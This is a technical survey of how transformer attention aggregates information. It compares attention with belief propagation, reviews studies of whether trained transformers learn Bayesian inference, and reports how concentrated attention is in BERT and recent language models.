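A sum keeps the count but can lose other information. The collections {1, 3} and {2, 2} both add up to 4. If we first encode 1, 2 and 3 as 1, 10 and 100, the sums are 101 and 20, and for collections of fewer than ten items the digits show how often each number occurs. *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (2026) states the general result that, for collections up to a fixed size, some encoding makes the sum different for every collection, but no encoding does this for a mean or a maximum.

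Zhang and Xie fixed attention by adding an unweighted sum to its output or multiplying the output by the number of neighbours. On a synthetic task of deciding whether a node belongs to a triangle, adding the sum raised a graph attention network's accuracy from 78.4% to 91.3%.

In a language model the problem is usually milder than in a graph. *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* points out that a mean distinguishes as much as a sum when items are varied and rarely repeat. In text, even two occurrences of the same word usually have different vectors, because their positions and contexts differ. A token that occurs exactly once can also serve as a reference, because copying every other token changes the proportions and therefore the average. The RASP program for finding the length of a text used the first token this way.

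### Factor graphs and belief propagation

The number of messages matters most when the messages are evidence. Belief propagation, which Judea Pearl introduced in 1982, starts from a joint probability distribution, which gives the probability of every combination of values for a set of variables. A factor graph represents this distribution as a product of smaller functions, or factors, each involving only a few variables. It has a node for every variable and every factor, and an edge wherever a factor involves a variable. *Tutorial on Factor Graph and Belief Propagation* uses this example:

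g(x₁, …, x₅) = f_A(x₁) f_B(x₂) f_C(x₁, x₂, x₃) f_D(x₃, x₄) f_E(x₃, x₅)

Suppose each variable is either true or false and we want the probability that x₃ is true. Done directly, this means adding up g over all 16 combinations of the other four variables, and then doing the same for x₃ false. But x₃ divides the graph into three branches, so we can add up each branch separately and multiply the results:

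[Σ f_A(x₁) f_B(x₂) f_C(x₁, x₂, x₃)] × [Σ f_D(x₃, x₄)] × [Σ f_E(x₃, x₅)]

The first sum runs over x₁ and x₂, the second over x₄ and the third over x₅, which makes 4 + 2 + 2 = 8 terms instead of 16. Each bracket is a message to x₃.

For factors that join two variables, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Attention Localization in Small Scale*, give the general rules. Let ψᵢⱼ be the factor between variables i and j, and let r and k stand for possible values of a variable. Up to a constant that makes each message sum to one, the rules are:

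- **Variable to factor:** variable i multiplies the messages for value k from all its other factors and sends the product to ψᵢⱼ.
- **Factor to variable:** the factor converts this message m about i into a message about j, Σᵣ ψᵢⱼ(r, k) m(r).
- **Belief:** variable j multiplies the messages for value k from all its factors, which gives its estimated probability of k.

The word "other" in the first rule prevents a variable's own evidence from coming straight back to it. In a tree, where only one path connects any two nodes, the messages that reach a variable come from separate branches, and the beliefs become exact after enough rounds. In a graph with loops, the same evidence can arrive by several routes and the algorithm can count it more than once, so the beliefs are generally approximate and may never settle.

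Attention differs from belief propagation in three ways. Belief propagation sums over the possible values of a variable and multiplies across neighbours, whereas attention sums across neighbours. Belief propagation also leaves out of each message what the receiver sent earlier, and attention has no such rule. Without a causal mask, information can pass from one token to another and back in two layers. With a mask it can't return, but the first token's content can still reach the third token both directly and through the second. Finally, attention computes new edge strengths in every layer, while belief propagation runs on one fixed graph.

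### Combining two pieces of evidence

Suppose a statement is equally likely to be true or false before any evidence, and two independent messages each give it a probability of 0.8. Belief propagation multiplies 0.8 by 0.8 to get 0.64 for true, and 0.2 by 0.2 to get 0.04 for false. Rescaled to sum to one, the probability of true is 0.64/0.68, or about 0.94. Equivalently, each message gives odds of 4 to 1 for true, and these multiply to 16 to 1. An attention head that averages the two probabilities returns 0.8, whatever weights it uses.

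Attention averages log-odds as it averages anything else, so converting probabilities to log-odds does not make it add up independent evidence. The log-odds, or logit, of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)), and independent evidence adds on this scale. If two independent pieces of evidence each give a probability of 0.8, each has log-odds of about 1.386, and their sum is 2.773, which corresponds to a probability of 0.94. Attention outputs their average, 1.386, which corresponds to 0.8.

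| Messages | Belief propagation | Mean probability | Mean log-odds, as a probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.8 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.9, 0.6 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| 0.8, 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| 0.8, 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A message of 0.5 contains no evidence, so it leaves the result of belief propagation unchanged, but it pulls both averages towards 0.5. In the table, the methods agree only when the two messages cancel out.

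If the number of messages is known, multiplying the mean log-odds by it gives the correct sum. A fixed text length is also enough if the tokens without messages have values of 0. Suppose ten tokens are visible, two of them have values of 1.386, and the rest have values of 0. Equal weights give a mean of 0.277, and an output matrix that multiplies by 10 gives the correct log-odds of 2.773. A broad head can therefore add up evidence exactly at one length. In a text of 20 tokens with the same two messages, the same matrix gives log-odds of 1.386, a probability of only 0.8. To correct this, the model would need to estimate the length and multiply by it, but a standard feed-forward layer can only approximate the product of two varying numbers.

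If both messages come from the same observation, the second adds nothing, so the average of 0.8 is right and 0.94 would be overconfident. Adding log-odds suits independent evidence, but the attention weights don't show whether the messages are independent.

### Two lookups and a feed-forward layer

Two peaked heads can solve the problem that one averaging head can't. One head attends to the token with the first message and the other to the token with the second. Their output matrices write to different coordinates of the residual stream, so the feed-forward layer can then combine both numbers into 0.94. If the tokens store log-odds, the two heads can even write to the same coordinates, because a layer adds the outputs of its heads instead of averaging them.

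Coppola (2026), in *Transformers are Bayesian Networks*, a single-author preprint, builds a transformer for belief propagation on this principle. Each node of the factor graph becomes one token, described by eight numbers that include its current belief, its own index and a neighbour's index. Each head attends to exactly one token. One copies the first neighbour's belief m₀ into a slot, and another copies the second neighbour's belief m₁ into a different slot. The feed-forward layer then computes

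σ(logit(m₀) + logit(m₁)) = m₀m₁ / (m₀m₁ + (1 − m₀)(1 − m₁))

where σ is the sigmoid function, which turns log-odds back into a probability. For nodes with more than two inputs, Coppola combines beliefs in pairs, so k inputs take about log₂ k layers and never more than two heads per layer. Since belief propagation is exact on trees, Coppola concludes that such a transformer computes exact probabilities on any tree-shaped factor graph, given enough passes.

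The principle is sound, but the construction as written has gaps. Coppola matches neighbours by multiplying two index numbers and says that the product peaks where the indices match. But for a positive query, the product is largest for the token with the largest index, whether or not that token is the neighbour. Placing the indices on a circle, as pairs (cos θ, sin θ), would fix this, because the dot product of two such pairs is largest when they are equal.

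The feed-forward layer has a similar problem. Coppola defines it as two matrix multiplications, each followed by a sigmoid. The update formula needs a logit, which this definition lacks. Such a layer could approximate the logit over a limited range, or the tokens could store log-odds from the start, but neither is the exact computation the preprint describes.

Coppola's update is also simpler than standard belief propagation, because it copies each neighbour's belief without passing it through a factor. Suppose a factor gives a weight of 0.9 when a variable and its neighbour have the same value and 0.1 when they differ. A neighbour's belief of 0.8 then becomes a message of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and two such messages combine to 0.89, instead of the 0.94 that two copied beliefs would give.

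An example in the preprint shows why the meaning of the inputs matters. The model updates its belief that Jack and Jill date, given a probability of 0.8 that Jack likes Jill and 0.4 that Jill likes Jack. Coppola calls attention an AND operation here because both inputs must be present before the feed-forward layer runs. The update gives about 0.73, but the probability that they like each other can't be more than 0.4, and would be 0.32 if the two were independent. The formula treats the inputs as two pieces of evidence for one statement rather than requiring both to be true.

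A construction like this can only show that suitable weights exist. Experiments are needed to test whether training finds them, and Coppola and others have studied that question too.

### A theorem that is true by definition

Coppola claims more broadly that every transformer with sigmoid feed-forward layers performs belief propagation, whatever its weights. The proof derives a factor graph from the transformer, with token positions as variables, attention weights as edges, and feed-forward weights as factors. One transformer layer is then one round of "weighted belief propagation" on that graph. Coppola calls the proof "definitional" because the graph is constructed to make the two computations the same.

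Coppola anticipates the objection that this is trivial, and replies that the identification is substantive because nobody designed the transformer as belief propagation. Coppola cites three matches that hold for any weights: the feed-forward layer computes the factor exactly, attention performs the gathering step, and the residual stream holds all the inputs together before the update.

This doesn't answer the objection. Belief propagation is informative because the factor graph defines a probability distribution before the algorithm runs, so one can check the algorithm's beliefs against the true probabilities. In Coppola's general theorem, the edges are attention weights, which change with the input and from layer to layer. The theorem doesn't specify an independent distribution to check the transformer's outputs against.

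The theorem also covers broad attention, where the gathering step averages the messages. Two messages of 0.8 in a single head then arrive as one message of 0.8, so "weighted belief propagation" includes computations that give different answers from belief propagation. Another of Coppola's theorems is that a sigmoid transformer gives exact probabilities for all inputs only if the feed-forward layer adds the two logits with weights of 1 and no offset, and each head routes a single neighbour's belief. Most of the transformers that the general theorem covers therefore don't compute exact probabilities.

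Coppola verified the theorems in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. This shows that the theorems follow from their definitions, but not that the definitions describe the transformers people use.

The restriction to sigmoid layers also matters because the original transformer's feed-forward layers use ReLU, which sets negative entries to zero, and Joshi notes that modern variants use SwiGLU. Coppola calls ReLU "compatible" with belief propagation because its outputs are never negative, but accepts that a ReLU model can produce the right probabilities without computing the quantities of belief propagation internally. SwiGLU's outputs can be negative, so even this looser argument doesn't cover it.

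Loops are a further obstacle. Coppola ran ordinary belief propagation, without a transformer, on 500 random graphs with three to six variables and one or two loops. It converged every time, and the mean error for each type of graph was below 0.004. Those results are little evidence of how it would behave on a graph that connects every pair of tokens. For a text of 1,000 tokens, such a graph has nearly 500,000 pairs and a vast number of loops.

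### Weights as uncertainty about which neighbour

Other derivations start from an explicit probabilistic model and identify the assumptions under which attention performs inference in it. *Structured Attention Networks* (Kim, Denton and colleagues, 2017) turns Bahdanau and colleagues' reading of attention weights as probabilities into such a model. Its one hidden variable is the input position to select, and the model assumes that exactly one position is correct. Each attention weight is therefore the probability that its position is the correct one. Because there are no other hidden variables to exchange messages with, inference only requires normalising the scores with softmax.

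Kim and colleagues then built models that do need belief propagation. One has a yes/no variable for each position and factors that link adjacent positions, so that the model can select whole phrases. The forward–backward algorithm, which is belief propagation on a chain, computes the probability of selecting each position. Suppose selecting token A adds 2 to the score, selecting token B adds nothing, and selecting both or neither adds another 2. Without the link, the selection probabilities are 0.88 for A and 0.50 for B. The link raises B's probability to 0.79 because of the evidence for A.

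The two probabilities now sum to 1.67, because the model can select several tokens or none. Multiplying each token's vector by its probability and adding the results therefore gives a sum of separate contributions rather than a weighted average. In another version, the hidden variables form a grammatical tree in which every word has exactly one parent. A word's weights over its possible parents sum to one again, but each weight also depends on the rest of the tree.

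These networks compute the weights by belief propagation, then use them to combine the vectors as usual. Lee and colleagues also apply belief propagation to the weights. They treat each row of an ordinary attention pattern as a probability distribution and run one round of message passing between rows, with a factor that favours different tokens, which spreads the attention more widely. They added this step because they think standard attention mainly captures direct connections between tokens, so their work doesn't suggest that attention already performs belief propagation.

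Singh and Buckley (2023), in *Attention as Implicit Structural Inference*, extend the hidden choice to the edges of a graph. The model doesn't know which edges exist, so it averages its prediction over the possible graphs φ, each weighted by its probability given the tokens x:

E[y | x] = Σ_φ p(φ | x) E[y | x, φ]

Under four assumptions, this becomes the standard attention formula:

- Each attending token has exactly one edge, and before matching, every possible edge is equally likely.
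- The edges of different attending tokens are independent of one another.
- The logarithm of an edge's strength is the score from its query and key.
- The prediction for a given edge is a linear function of the vector at its other end.

An attention weight is again the probability that a token is the right neighbour, which changes the meaning of a broad row. In Joshi's picture, a broad row has many active edges, whereas for Singh and Buckley it has one edge whose destination is uncertain. The average is then taken over the possible lookups, weighted by their probabilities.

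This interpretation depends mostly on the assumptions about edges and scores. Any positive weights that sum to one can be read as the probabilities of some hidden choice, so the use of softmax is not by itself evidence that a model represents such a choice. The framework is more useful for designing new mechanisms, since changing an assumption changes the formula. For example, if each input must be assigned to one of several summary vectors, softmax normalises over the summaries instead of the inputs. This is the central step of slot attention, a method for separating objects in a scene.

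### Weights as reliability

*Neural Expectation-Maximization and Meta-Models* (Fu, 2026), another single-author preprint, gives a different derivation, in which averaging is the correct way to combine messages. It starts from max-product belief propagation, which looks for the most probable values of the variables by replacing the sum over each variable's values with a maximum. Each token has a hidden variable, which is a vector, and stores the current best estimate of it.

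Fu assumes that factors linking more than two variables can be approximated by products of pairwise factors. Each message then has a best estimate ẑⱼᵢ, the value of variable i that the message from j favours most. Near this peak, Fu approximates the message's logarithm by a quadratic curve, as if the message were a bell curve. The curve's sharpness is the message's precision, the inverse of its variance, and Fu assumes that it is the same in every direction. The combined best estimate is then a precision-weighted average:

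ẑᵢ = Σⱼ cⱼᵢ αⱼᵢ ẑⱼᵢ / Σⱼ cⱼᵢ αⱼᵢ

Here αⱼᵢ is the precision, and cⱼᵢ is 1 if j is a neighbour of i and 0 otherwise. If we set cⱼᵢαⱼᵢ to exp(qᵢ · kⱼ) and the estimate ẑⱼᵢ to the value vⱼ, we get softmax attention.

Whether averaging is correct depends on what the values represent, which resolves part of the conflict with the worked example. If two messages of 0.8 are equally reliable estimates of an unknown quantity, such as a length in metres, the best combined estimate is 0.8. If they are probabilities that a statement is true, the combined probability is 0.94.

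Even when attention combines measurements, it loses their total precision. Two independent, equally precise measurements have twice the precision of one, so their combined estimate should count for more in the next round. The total precision is the denominator of Fu's formula, which corresponds to the softmax denominator. Attention divides by this denominator but doesn't pass it on, which is also why a head could not distinguish one copy of a neighbourhood from two.

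In Fu's account, a small attention weight can mean either that a token is not a neighbour or that it is a neighbour with an unreliable message, and the product cⱼᵢαⱼᵢ doesn't distinguish the two cases. Singh and Buckley also connect whether a token is a neighbour with how reliable its message is. When they apply their approach to predictive coding, a theory of how brains correct their predictions, the softmax terms play the same role as precisions.

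The last steps of Fu's derivation are choices that make the formulas match, and the model doesn't require them. Precisions must be positive, but they don't have to be exponentials of dot products. In belief propagation, the message from j to i also depends on the factor between them and leaves out what i sent earlier. But an attention value vⱼ comes from token j alone and is the same for every receiver. As evidence, Fu clustered the final vectors of four text encoders and found that the parts of compound words group together, but many other accounts of transformers would also predict this.

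The two meanings of a weight can lead to the same output. Suppose two tokens have values of 10 and 2 and weights of 0.8 and 0.2, so the output is 8.4. If the weights are probabilities of being the right neighbour, the true answer is either 10 or 2, and 8.4 is a compromise that can't be right. If they are relative precisions, 8.4 is the best estimate and more reliable than either value alone. A later layer should treat 8.4 as provisional in the first case and rely on it in the second, but the head's weights and output don't show which case applies.

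## Do transformers trained on problems with a known exact solution learn belief propagation?

Small transformers learn to give almost the same probabilities as belief propagation on artificial problems with known exact answers. It is much less certain whether they compute those probabilities by the same steps, and the model whose attention researchers understand best uses different ones.

If a transformer's answers match the exact solution, that is weak evidence about how it computes them, because training pushes any sufficiently flexible model towards the exact probabilities. Suppose symbol A follows a given context 70% of the time and symbol B follows it 30% of the time. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is lowest on average when the model predicts 0.7 and 0.3, even though each training example contains only one of the two symbols. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*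 (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) gives the general result, which holds for every architecture.

Probing and interventions give more direct evidence about the model's steps. In probing, researchers train a small separate network to read some quantity from the model's internal vectors. If this works, the vectors contain the information, but the model may not use it. In an intervention, researchers change part of the model, for example by switching off a head, and measure the effect on its predictions.

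### Two variables and one factor

Coppola, who constructed a transformer for belief propagation by hand, also tested whether training produces one. Coppola generated 20,000 factor graphs, each with two true-or-false variables joined by a single factor. The factor has four weights, one for each combination of values, drawn at random between 0.05 and 1. Coppola then trained a transformer with two layers, two heads per layer and about 5,000 parameters on 18,000 of these graphs to predict the probability that each variable is true. Its mean error on the other 2,000 was 0.00075.

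Coppola concludes that training finds the weights of belief propagation, but the only evidence is that the trained model's outputs match the exact solution. Coppola doesn't report the model's attention weights, so we can't tell whether its attention was peaked, broad or based on position. The model also used ReLU, so Coppola's proofs about sigmoid layers don't show what it computes internally. Coppola predicts how the heads are structured but leaves that prediction for others to test.

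The task is also too simple to distinguish belief propagation from other methods. With one factor, the probability that the first variable is true is the total weight of the cases where it is true, divided by the weight of all cases. If the weights are 0.9 for both true, 0.3 for only the first, 0.2 for only the second and 0.6 for neither, the probability is 1.2/2.0, or 0.6. Each variable receives only one message, so the model never has to multiply messages, which is the step where averaging gives the wrong result.

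Coppola's hand-built weights, as the preprint describes them, wouldn't solve this task. They combine the neighbours' beliefs, which all start at 0.5, and combining 0.5 with 0.5 gives 0.5. The exact answers for one test graph were about 0.73 and 0.44. The trained model came within 0.0021 of both, so it must compute something the hand-built weights leave out.

### Sequences generated on a tree

*How Transformers Learn Structured Data* (Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues, 2024) uses a problem that requires combining messages. The root of a tree is one of four possible symbols. It produces a pair of child symbols, each child produces its own pair, and after four generations the tree has 16 leaves. The model receives only the leaves. A fixed table gives the probability of each pair of children for each parent, and no pair can come from two different parents, so the table and all 16 leaves are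 enough to reconstruct the whole tree.

Raising the filtering parameter k removes long-range structure. At k = 0, the tree is complete. For larger k, the process draws the 2ᵏ symbols at level k independently given the root, then generates the rest of the tree as usual. Leaves within a block of 2⁴⁻ᵏ are still related through the tree, but separate blocks are related only through the root. At k = 4, every leaf depends on the root alone.

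Belief propagation gives the exact probabilities for any k. It first works up the tree, computing a message about each parent by multiplying the messages from its two children and summing over the possible pairs. It then passes messages back down. Garnier-Brun and colleagues compared this algorithm with four-layer transformers that had one head per layer and no causal mask. Some models learned to predict the root, and others learned to predict one masked leaf.

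With enough training data, the models reached the accuracy of belief propagation on both tasks. The more informative tests used data unlike the training data, where a low training loss doesn't guarantee a match. A model trained on complete trees and tested on filtered sequences matched the accuracy of a belief propagation algorithm that wrongly assumes a complete tree, even though that algorithm isn't optimal on such data. In the masked-leaf task, the model's full probabilities also agreed closely with those of belief propagation on ordinary sequences and, with more scatter, on sequences of random symbols.

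The models learned the tree from the bottom up. In the masked-leaf task, their predictions first came closest to those of the belief propagation algorithm for k = 4, which uses only each leaf's relation to the root, and then to those for k = 3, 2, 1 and finally 0. Accuracy on the filtered test sets changed in steps as the model learned each level. In the root task, accuracy on the most heavily filtered data rose and then fell, because the model had begun to rely on long-range structure that these data lack.

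### Attention maps and ancestors

Garnier-Brun and colleagues averaged each layer's attention pattern over 10,000 sequences in the masked-leaf task. At k = 4 the attention weights were nearly uniform. At k = 3 they concentrated on neighbouring pairs of leaves, and at lower k they formed blocks of up to about 2⁴⁻ᵏ tokens. For complete or nearly complete trees, successive layers followed successive levels of the tree, as the upward pass of belief propagation does.

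These maps show that attention depended on position, but they are averages, so they don't show how peaked attention was on any one sequence. A head that puts all its weight on one leaf in the block, but a different leaf each time, would produce much the same map as a head that always spreads its weight evenly over the block.

The uniform maps at k = 4 also have more than one possible explanation. Garnier-Brun and colleagues attribute them to the model not needing to combine the symbols before the final readout. In the masked-leaf task, though, the other 15 leaves are evidence about the root and so about the missing leaf. The model's answer is read from the masked position alone, so that evidence can reach it only through attention. The uniform attention may therefore be pooling evidence. Uniform weights would work for this because every sequence has 16 symbols, so multiplying an average of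 log-probabilities by a fixed number gives their sum. Switching off the uniform attention would test this explanation, but the study includes no interventions.

The probes give more direct evidence of what the layers contain. For each layer, a small network predicted a leaf's ancestors from that leaf's vector alone. It was accurate for the parent after the first layer, for the grandparent after the second, and so on, but less accurate for higher ancestors. A single leaf usually doesn't determine its distant ancestors, so attention must have brought in information from the rest of the block. The probes for different layers used the same training examples, so their training alone can't explain the differences between layers. In models trained on filtered data, the probes recovered ancestors only up to the level where the filtering began.

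Garnier-Brun and colleagues designed a set of weights by hand to show that four layers are enough. Ordinary belief propagation on this tree needs eight steps, four up and four down. Their version avoids the downward pass by storing, at each leaf, a separate partial result for every possible value of an ancestor. This takes 28 numbers per token, fewer than the 128 in the trained models.

Attention in the hand-built version is broad, but it gives the same output as a lookup. At each level, a leaf attends equally to all the leaves in the neighbouring branch. Those leaves already hold the same message about that branch, so their average equals the message at any one of them. The feed-forward layer then multiplies this message by the leaf's own.

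Garnier-Brun and colleagues state that their construction "does not represent an exact explanation of the trained transformer computation". The construction uses separate slots for position and content, which training didn't impose. In the root task, only single-layer models needed far more data, and three-layer models did about as well as four-layer ones, so the task doesn't require one layer per level of the tree. The trained models reproduce belief propagation's outputs and build up the tree in a similar order, but nobody has shown that they compute its messages.

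### A sum in place of a recursion

Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) could say more about the mechanism because they studied a smaller model. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, they trained single-layer transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves between hidden states and emits a visible symbol at each step. Theirs had three states, A, B and C, and three symbols, a, b and c. Each state emits its matching symbol with probability α and each of the other two with probability (1 − α)/2. At every step, the process moves to each of the other two states with probability x and otherwise stays where it is.

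The exact method for finding the current state is belief propagation along a chain. It takes the belief after the previous symbol, allows for a possible change of state, multiplies by the probability of the new symbol under each state, and rescales. Each update depends on the previous one, so ten symbols take ten updates in a row.

One attention layer can't work this way. It reads all the tokens at once, and given the weights, what each token contributes depends on that token alone. Piotrowski and colleagues therefore changed the exact equations to respect this limit:

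belief ≈ π + Σₛ [P(current state | symbol s) − π]

Here π is the belief before seeing any symbols, 1/3 for each state. Each bracket is the correction that symbol s would justify if it were the only evidence. The paper calls this a constrained belief update.

Take α = 0.6 and x = 0.15, one of the settings they tested. Seeing an "a" raises the probability of state A from 0.333 to 0.6, a correction of 0.267. The correction shrinks by a factor of 1 − 3x, or 0.55, with every further step, because the process may have changed state since. For a run of a's, the two methods give these probabilities for state A:

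| Symbols seen | Exact update | Sum of separate corrections |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| a, a | 0.735 | 0.747 |
| a, a, a | 0.788 | 0.827 |
| a very long run of a's | 0.818 | 0.926 |

The sum is close for short runs but too high for long ones. If states persist longer, it can exceed 1, which no probability can. With x = 0.05, just three a's in a row would give 1.02.

In the trained models, attention closely followed the constrained update. The weight on a token n steps back fell roughly as (1 − 3x)ⁿ and hardly depended on which symbols were present, so attention was based on position and encoded how much to discount old evidence. The values carried the evidence itself, pointing in one of three directions depending on the symbol. A long row of weights, each 0.55 times the one before, would have an effective number of about 4.6 tokens, which is neither sharply peaked nor very broad.

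This head doesn't perform a lookup, because it doesn't select tokens by matching their content. It also avoids a weakness of averaging, the loss of the total amount of evidence. The attention weights fall off so quickly that the softmax denominator hardly changes as the text grows, so scaling up the value vectors can turn the weighted average into the required sum for text of almost any length. The trained model's value vectors had about the right lengths for this. The first token received extra weight from the second, and its value vector was correspondingly shorter.

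The theory also predicts when one head isn't enough. If x is greater than 1/3, then 1 − 3x is negative, and a symbol that favours state A now is evidence against A one step later and for it again two steps later. Attention weights can't be negative, so a single head can't produce these alternating signs. Single-head models did worse in this case and represented the beliefs incompletely. Models with two heads succeeded. The values in their two heads pointed in opposite directions, so one head added evidence and the other subtracted it.

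The feed-forward layer then corrects the sum. The vectors matched the constrained update after attention and the exact beliefs after the feed-forward layer. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) had already found these exact beliefs in the residual stream of trained transformers. The single-layer model therefore approximates them by adding up separate pieces of evidence and correcting the total, without the chain of updates that belief propagation would use. Piotrowski and colleagues report that in models with more layers, later layers refine the representations.

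This evidence goes well beyond matching outputs, because it connects the attention weights, values and internal vectors to one set of equations. But not all of it tests predictions made in advance, because Piotrowski and colleagues noticed that the attention weights decayed in trained models and used this to develop the theory. The theory then gave formulas for the values and the token embeddings. The embeddings at the first two positions had the opposite sign to the prediction, for reasons they don't yet understand. The fit after attention was best for α between 0.2 and 0.6. They compared separately trained models with one and two heads but report no interventions on a trained model.

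### Removing layers and heads

Agarwal and colleagues did intervene. In one of their tasks, a hidden rule pairs each of 20 inputs with a different output, and the model sees some of the pairs before it gets a new input. After nine pairs, the exact answer gives each of the 11 unused outputs a probability of 1/11. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible rules, so the model can't memorise them. A transformer with six layers and six heads per layer matched the entropy of the exact answer to within about 0.003 bits on average.

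Their second main task was a hidden Markov model with five states, whose rules changed with every sequence and were given at its start. A nine-layer transformer trained on sequences of 20 observations had a mean entropy error of 0.000075 bits at that length and 0.029 bits at 50 observations. A similar-sized transformer in their comparison of architectures had an error of 0.049 bits, so the high precision depends on the details of the model and its training.

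In the pairing task, removing any one layer increased the error more than tenfold. Removing heads one at a time showed that one head in the first layer mattered far more than any other, while many later heads were partly redundant. These results show that the model depends on every layer, but not that the layers carry out Bayesian updates. Removing a layer removes both its attention and its feed-forward part, so this result doesn't separate their roles.

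Agarwal and colleagues describe attention in this model as broad in the first layer and sharply concentrated by the last. They interpret the change as the gradual elimination of candidates, with late attention focused on the outputs that remain possible. But those outputs have not yet appeared, so the text contains no output tokens for them that a head could attend to. The published comparison also shows the cosine similarity between queries and keys, which ignores their lengths, instead of the attention weights. It is better evidence that matching narrows across layers than that the narrow matching picks out the remaining candidates.

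Another model trained on the hidden Markov task had no attention in its top two layers. Its error was only 0.0016 bits at the training length, but at 50 observations it was 1.79 bits, about 62 times the full model's error. Attention in those layers was therefore mostly unnecessary for good answers at the training length but essential for longer sequences. Two models can give nearly exact answers on the training distribution and still have learned different computations.

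They also used probes to argue that feed-forward layers do most of the numerical updating while attention directs information to the right place. The probes estimated the entropy of the exact answer before and after each part of a layer, but the results are hard to interpret because their description gives opposite meanings to the sign of the change. Piotrowski and colleagues' model gives clearer evidence for a similar division, although its attention also does part of the calculation by adding up the evidence.

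A companion preprint, *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs* (2025), goes further and describes attention weights in these small models as aligned with the exact probabilities to within about 0.05 bits. If so, an attention weight could be read as a degree of belief. But attention weights can't be read this way in every transformer that approximates exact inference, because the weights in Piotrowski and colleagues' models barely changed with the symbols, while the exact beliefs depended on those symbols.

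## How concentrated is attention in trained language models?

Trained language models usually give most of their attention weight to a small fraction of the visible tokens. In a long text, that fraction can still be hundreds or thousands of tokens. Much of the weight often goes to the first token, regardless of the text's content.

A simple test of concentration is whether attention rows are close to one-hot, with one weight near 1 and the rest near 0. A plausible guess is that in most heads they aren't, and the largest weight is well below 90%. The surveys below test this guess only indirectly, because they mostly report entropies or how many tokens hold a given share of the weight.

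### Early measurements on BERT

BERT's base version has 12 layers of 12 heads and no causal mask, so each token can attend to tokens on both sides. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) ran 1,000 Wikipedia segments of at most 128 tokens through the model and averaged the entropy of each head's attention rows. Some heads, especially in the lower layers, were very broad and typically gave no single word more than 10% of their weight. Others were much narrower. Four heads gave more than half of their weight, on average, to the previous token, and five gave more than half to the next one.

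Clark and colleagues also measured attention from the special token that BERT places at the start of every input. During training, BERT uses this token's final vector to predict whether two passages belong together. In the last layer, the token's attention had an average entropy of 3.89, an effective number of about 49 tokens. Uniform attention over 128 tokens would have an entropy of 4.85.

For each of the same 144 heads, Ramsauer and colleagues counted the tokens needed to reach 90% of the attention weight in each row. They took each head's median count over many texts and compared it with the text length N, which was 512 tokens.

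| Class | Tokens holding 90% of the weight | At N = 512 | Where the class is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, very large | More than N/2 | More than 256 | First layer |
| II, large | N/8 to N/2 | 65 to 256 | Layers 3 to 5 |
| III, medium | N/32 to N/8 | 17 to 64 | Last layers |
| IV, small | Up to N/32 | Up to 16 | Layers 6 to 8 |

Even class IV doesn't require a one-hot row. If 16 tokens share 90% of the weight equally, the largest weight is under 6%. Class I can include rows with one dominant token, such as the earlier row with one token at 0.5 and a hundred at 0.005 each.

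The narrow heads in layers 6 to 8 may also be narrow partly because they attend to the separator token, which marks the end of each passage. Clark and colleagues found that over half of BERT's attention in layers 6 to 10 went to this token. It usually occurs twice in an input, so uniform attention would give the two copies a combined weight of about 1/64. A count of the tokens that hold 90% of the weight treats a separator like any other token.

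Ramsauer and colleagues also followed a smaller BERT through 1.45 million training steps. Many heads in its middle layers moved into class IV after about 9,000 to 10,000 steps, during a large drop in the training loss, and changed little afterwards. Ramsauer and colleagues left open whether this narrowing helps the model or is a harmful side effect.

### Recent models

Most of the recent measurements come from attempts to process long texts more efficiently. To generate each new token, a model normally reads the keys and values of all earlier tokens, and much of that work is unnecessary if only a few of those tokens receive much weight.

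*Exploiting Sparsity for Long Context Inference* (2025) examined Llama-3-8B on 50 texts of 4,000 tokens, made from pieces of Wikipedia articles. For the last token of each text, it counted how many tokens each head needed to reach 75% of its attention weight. The counts were small compared with 4,000, especially in the deeper layers, while the first layer spread its weight more widely. On texts of 1,000 tokens, attention entropy likewise fell sharply after the first layer.

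In *Twilight*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) call peaked rows "focused" and flat rows "diffuse", and show that both occur in real models. In their example of a focused row, the weight is on tokens at the beginning and end of the text. Because rows differ so much, *Twilight* replaces a fixed number of tokens with top-p selection, which keeps the fewest tokens whose weights add up to a chosen share p. In a timing test on a retrieval task with 32,000 tokens, an existing method first selected 8,192 tokens, and top-p selection cut these to 256, under 1% of the text. *Twilight* estimates the weights from compressed keys, so 256 is an approximate count of the tokens that hold the chosen share.

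*MOIRA* (2026) reports larger numbers for Llama-3.1-8B. It counted the tokens needed to reach 95% of the attention weight. This took most of the context in the first layer and about a tenth of it in most other layers, or roughly 3,200 tokens in a 32,000-token text. By the thresholds for BERT, a tenth of the context would fall in class III, although the BERT survey counted the tokens needed to reach only 90% of the weight.

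Part of the difference comes from what *MOIRA* counts as a row. In Llama-3.1-8B, each group of heads shares one set of keys and values, and *MOIRA* averaged the weights of the heads in each group before counting. This can make attention look broader than it is in any single head. For example, if two heads each put all their weight on a different token, their average has two weights of 0.5.

*DisSparse* (2026) also used a 95% target and recorded the token counts over 256 generation steps on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. In Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-32B and Gemma-2-27B, the earliest layers needed the most tokens. Groups of heads within the same layer also differed greatly. In layer 8 of Qwen3-32B, one group needed up to about 3,500 tokens, while three others needed comparatively few.

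Gemma-2-27B alternates between global layers and local layers, which attend only to the most recent 4,096 tokens. In one local layer, every group of heads needed fewer than about 1,000 tokens. In one global layer, a single group needed between 1,000 and 3,400 tokens on most steps and the others needed almost none, so an average over that layer would not describe any group well.

Some heads are almost perfectly one-hot. *From Rigid to Dynamic* (2026) plotted the entropy of individual heads across queries and found some that stayed below about 0.00001. At that entropy, the top token has all but about a millionth of the weight.

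### With and without the first token

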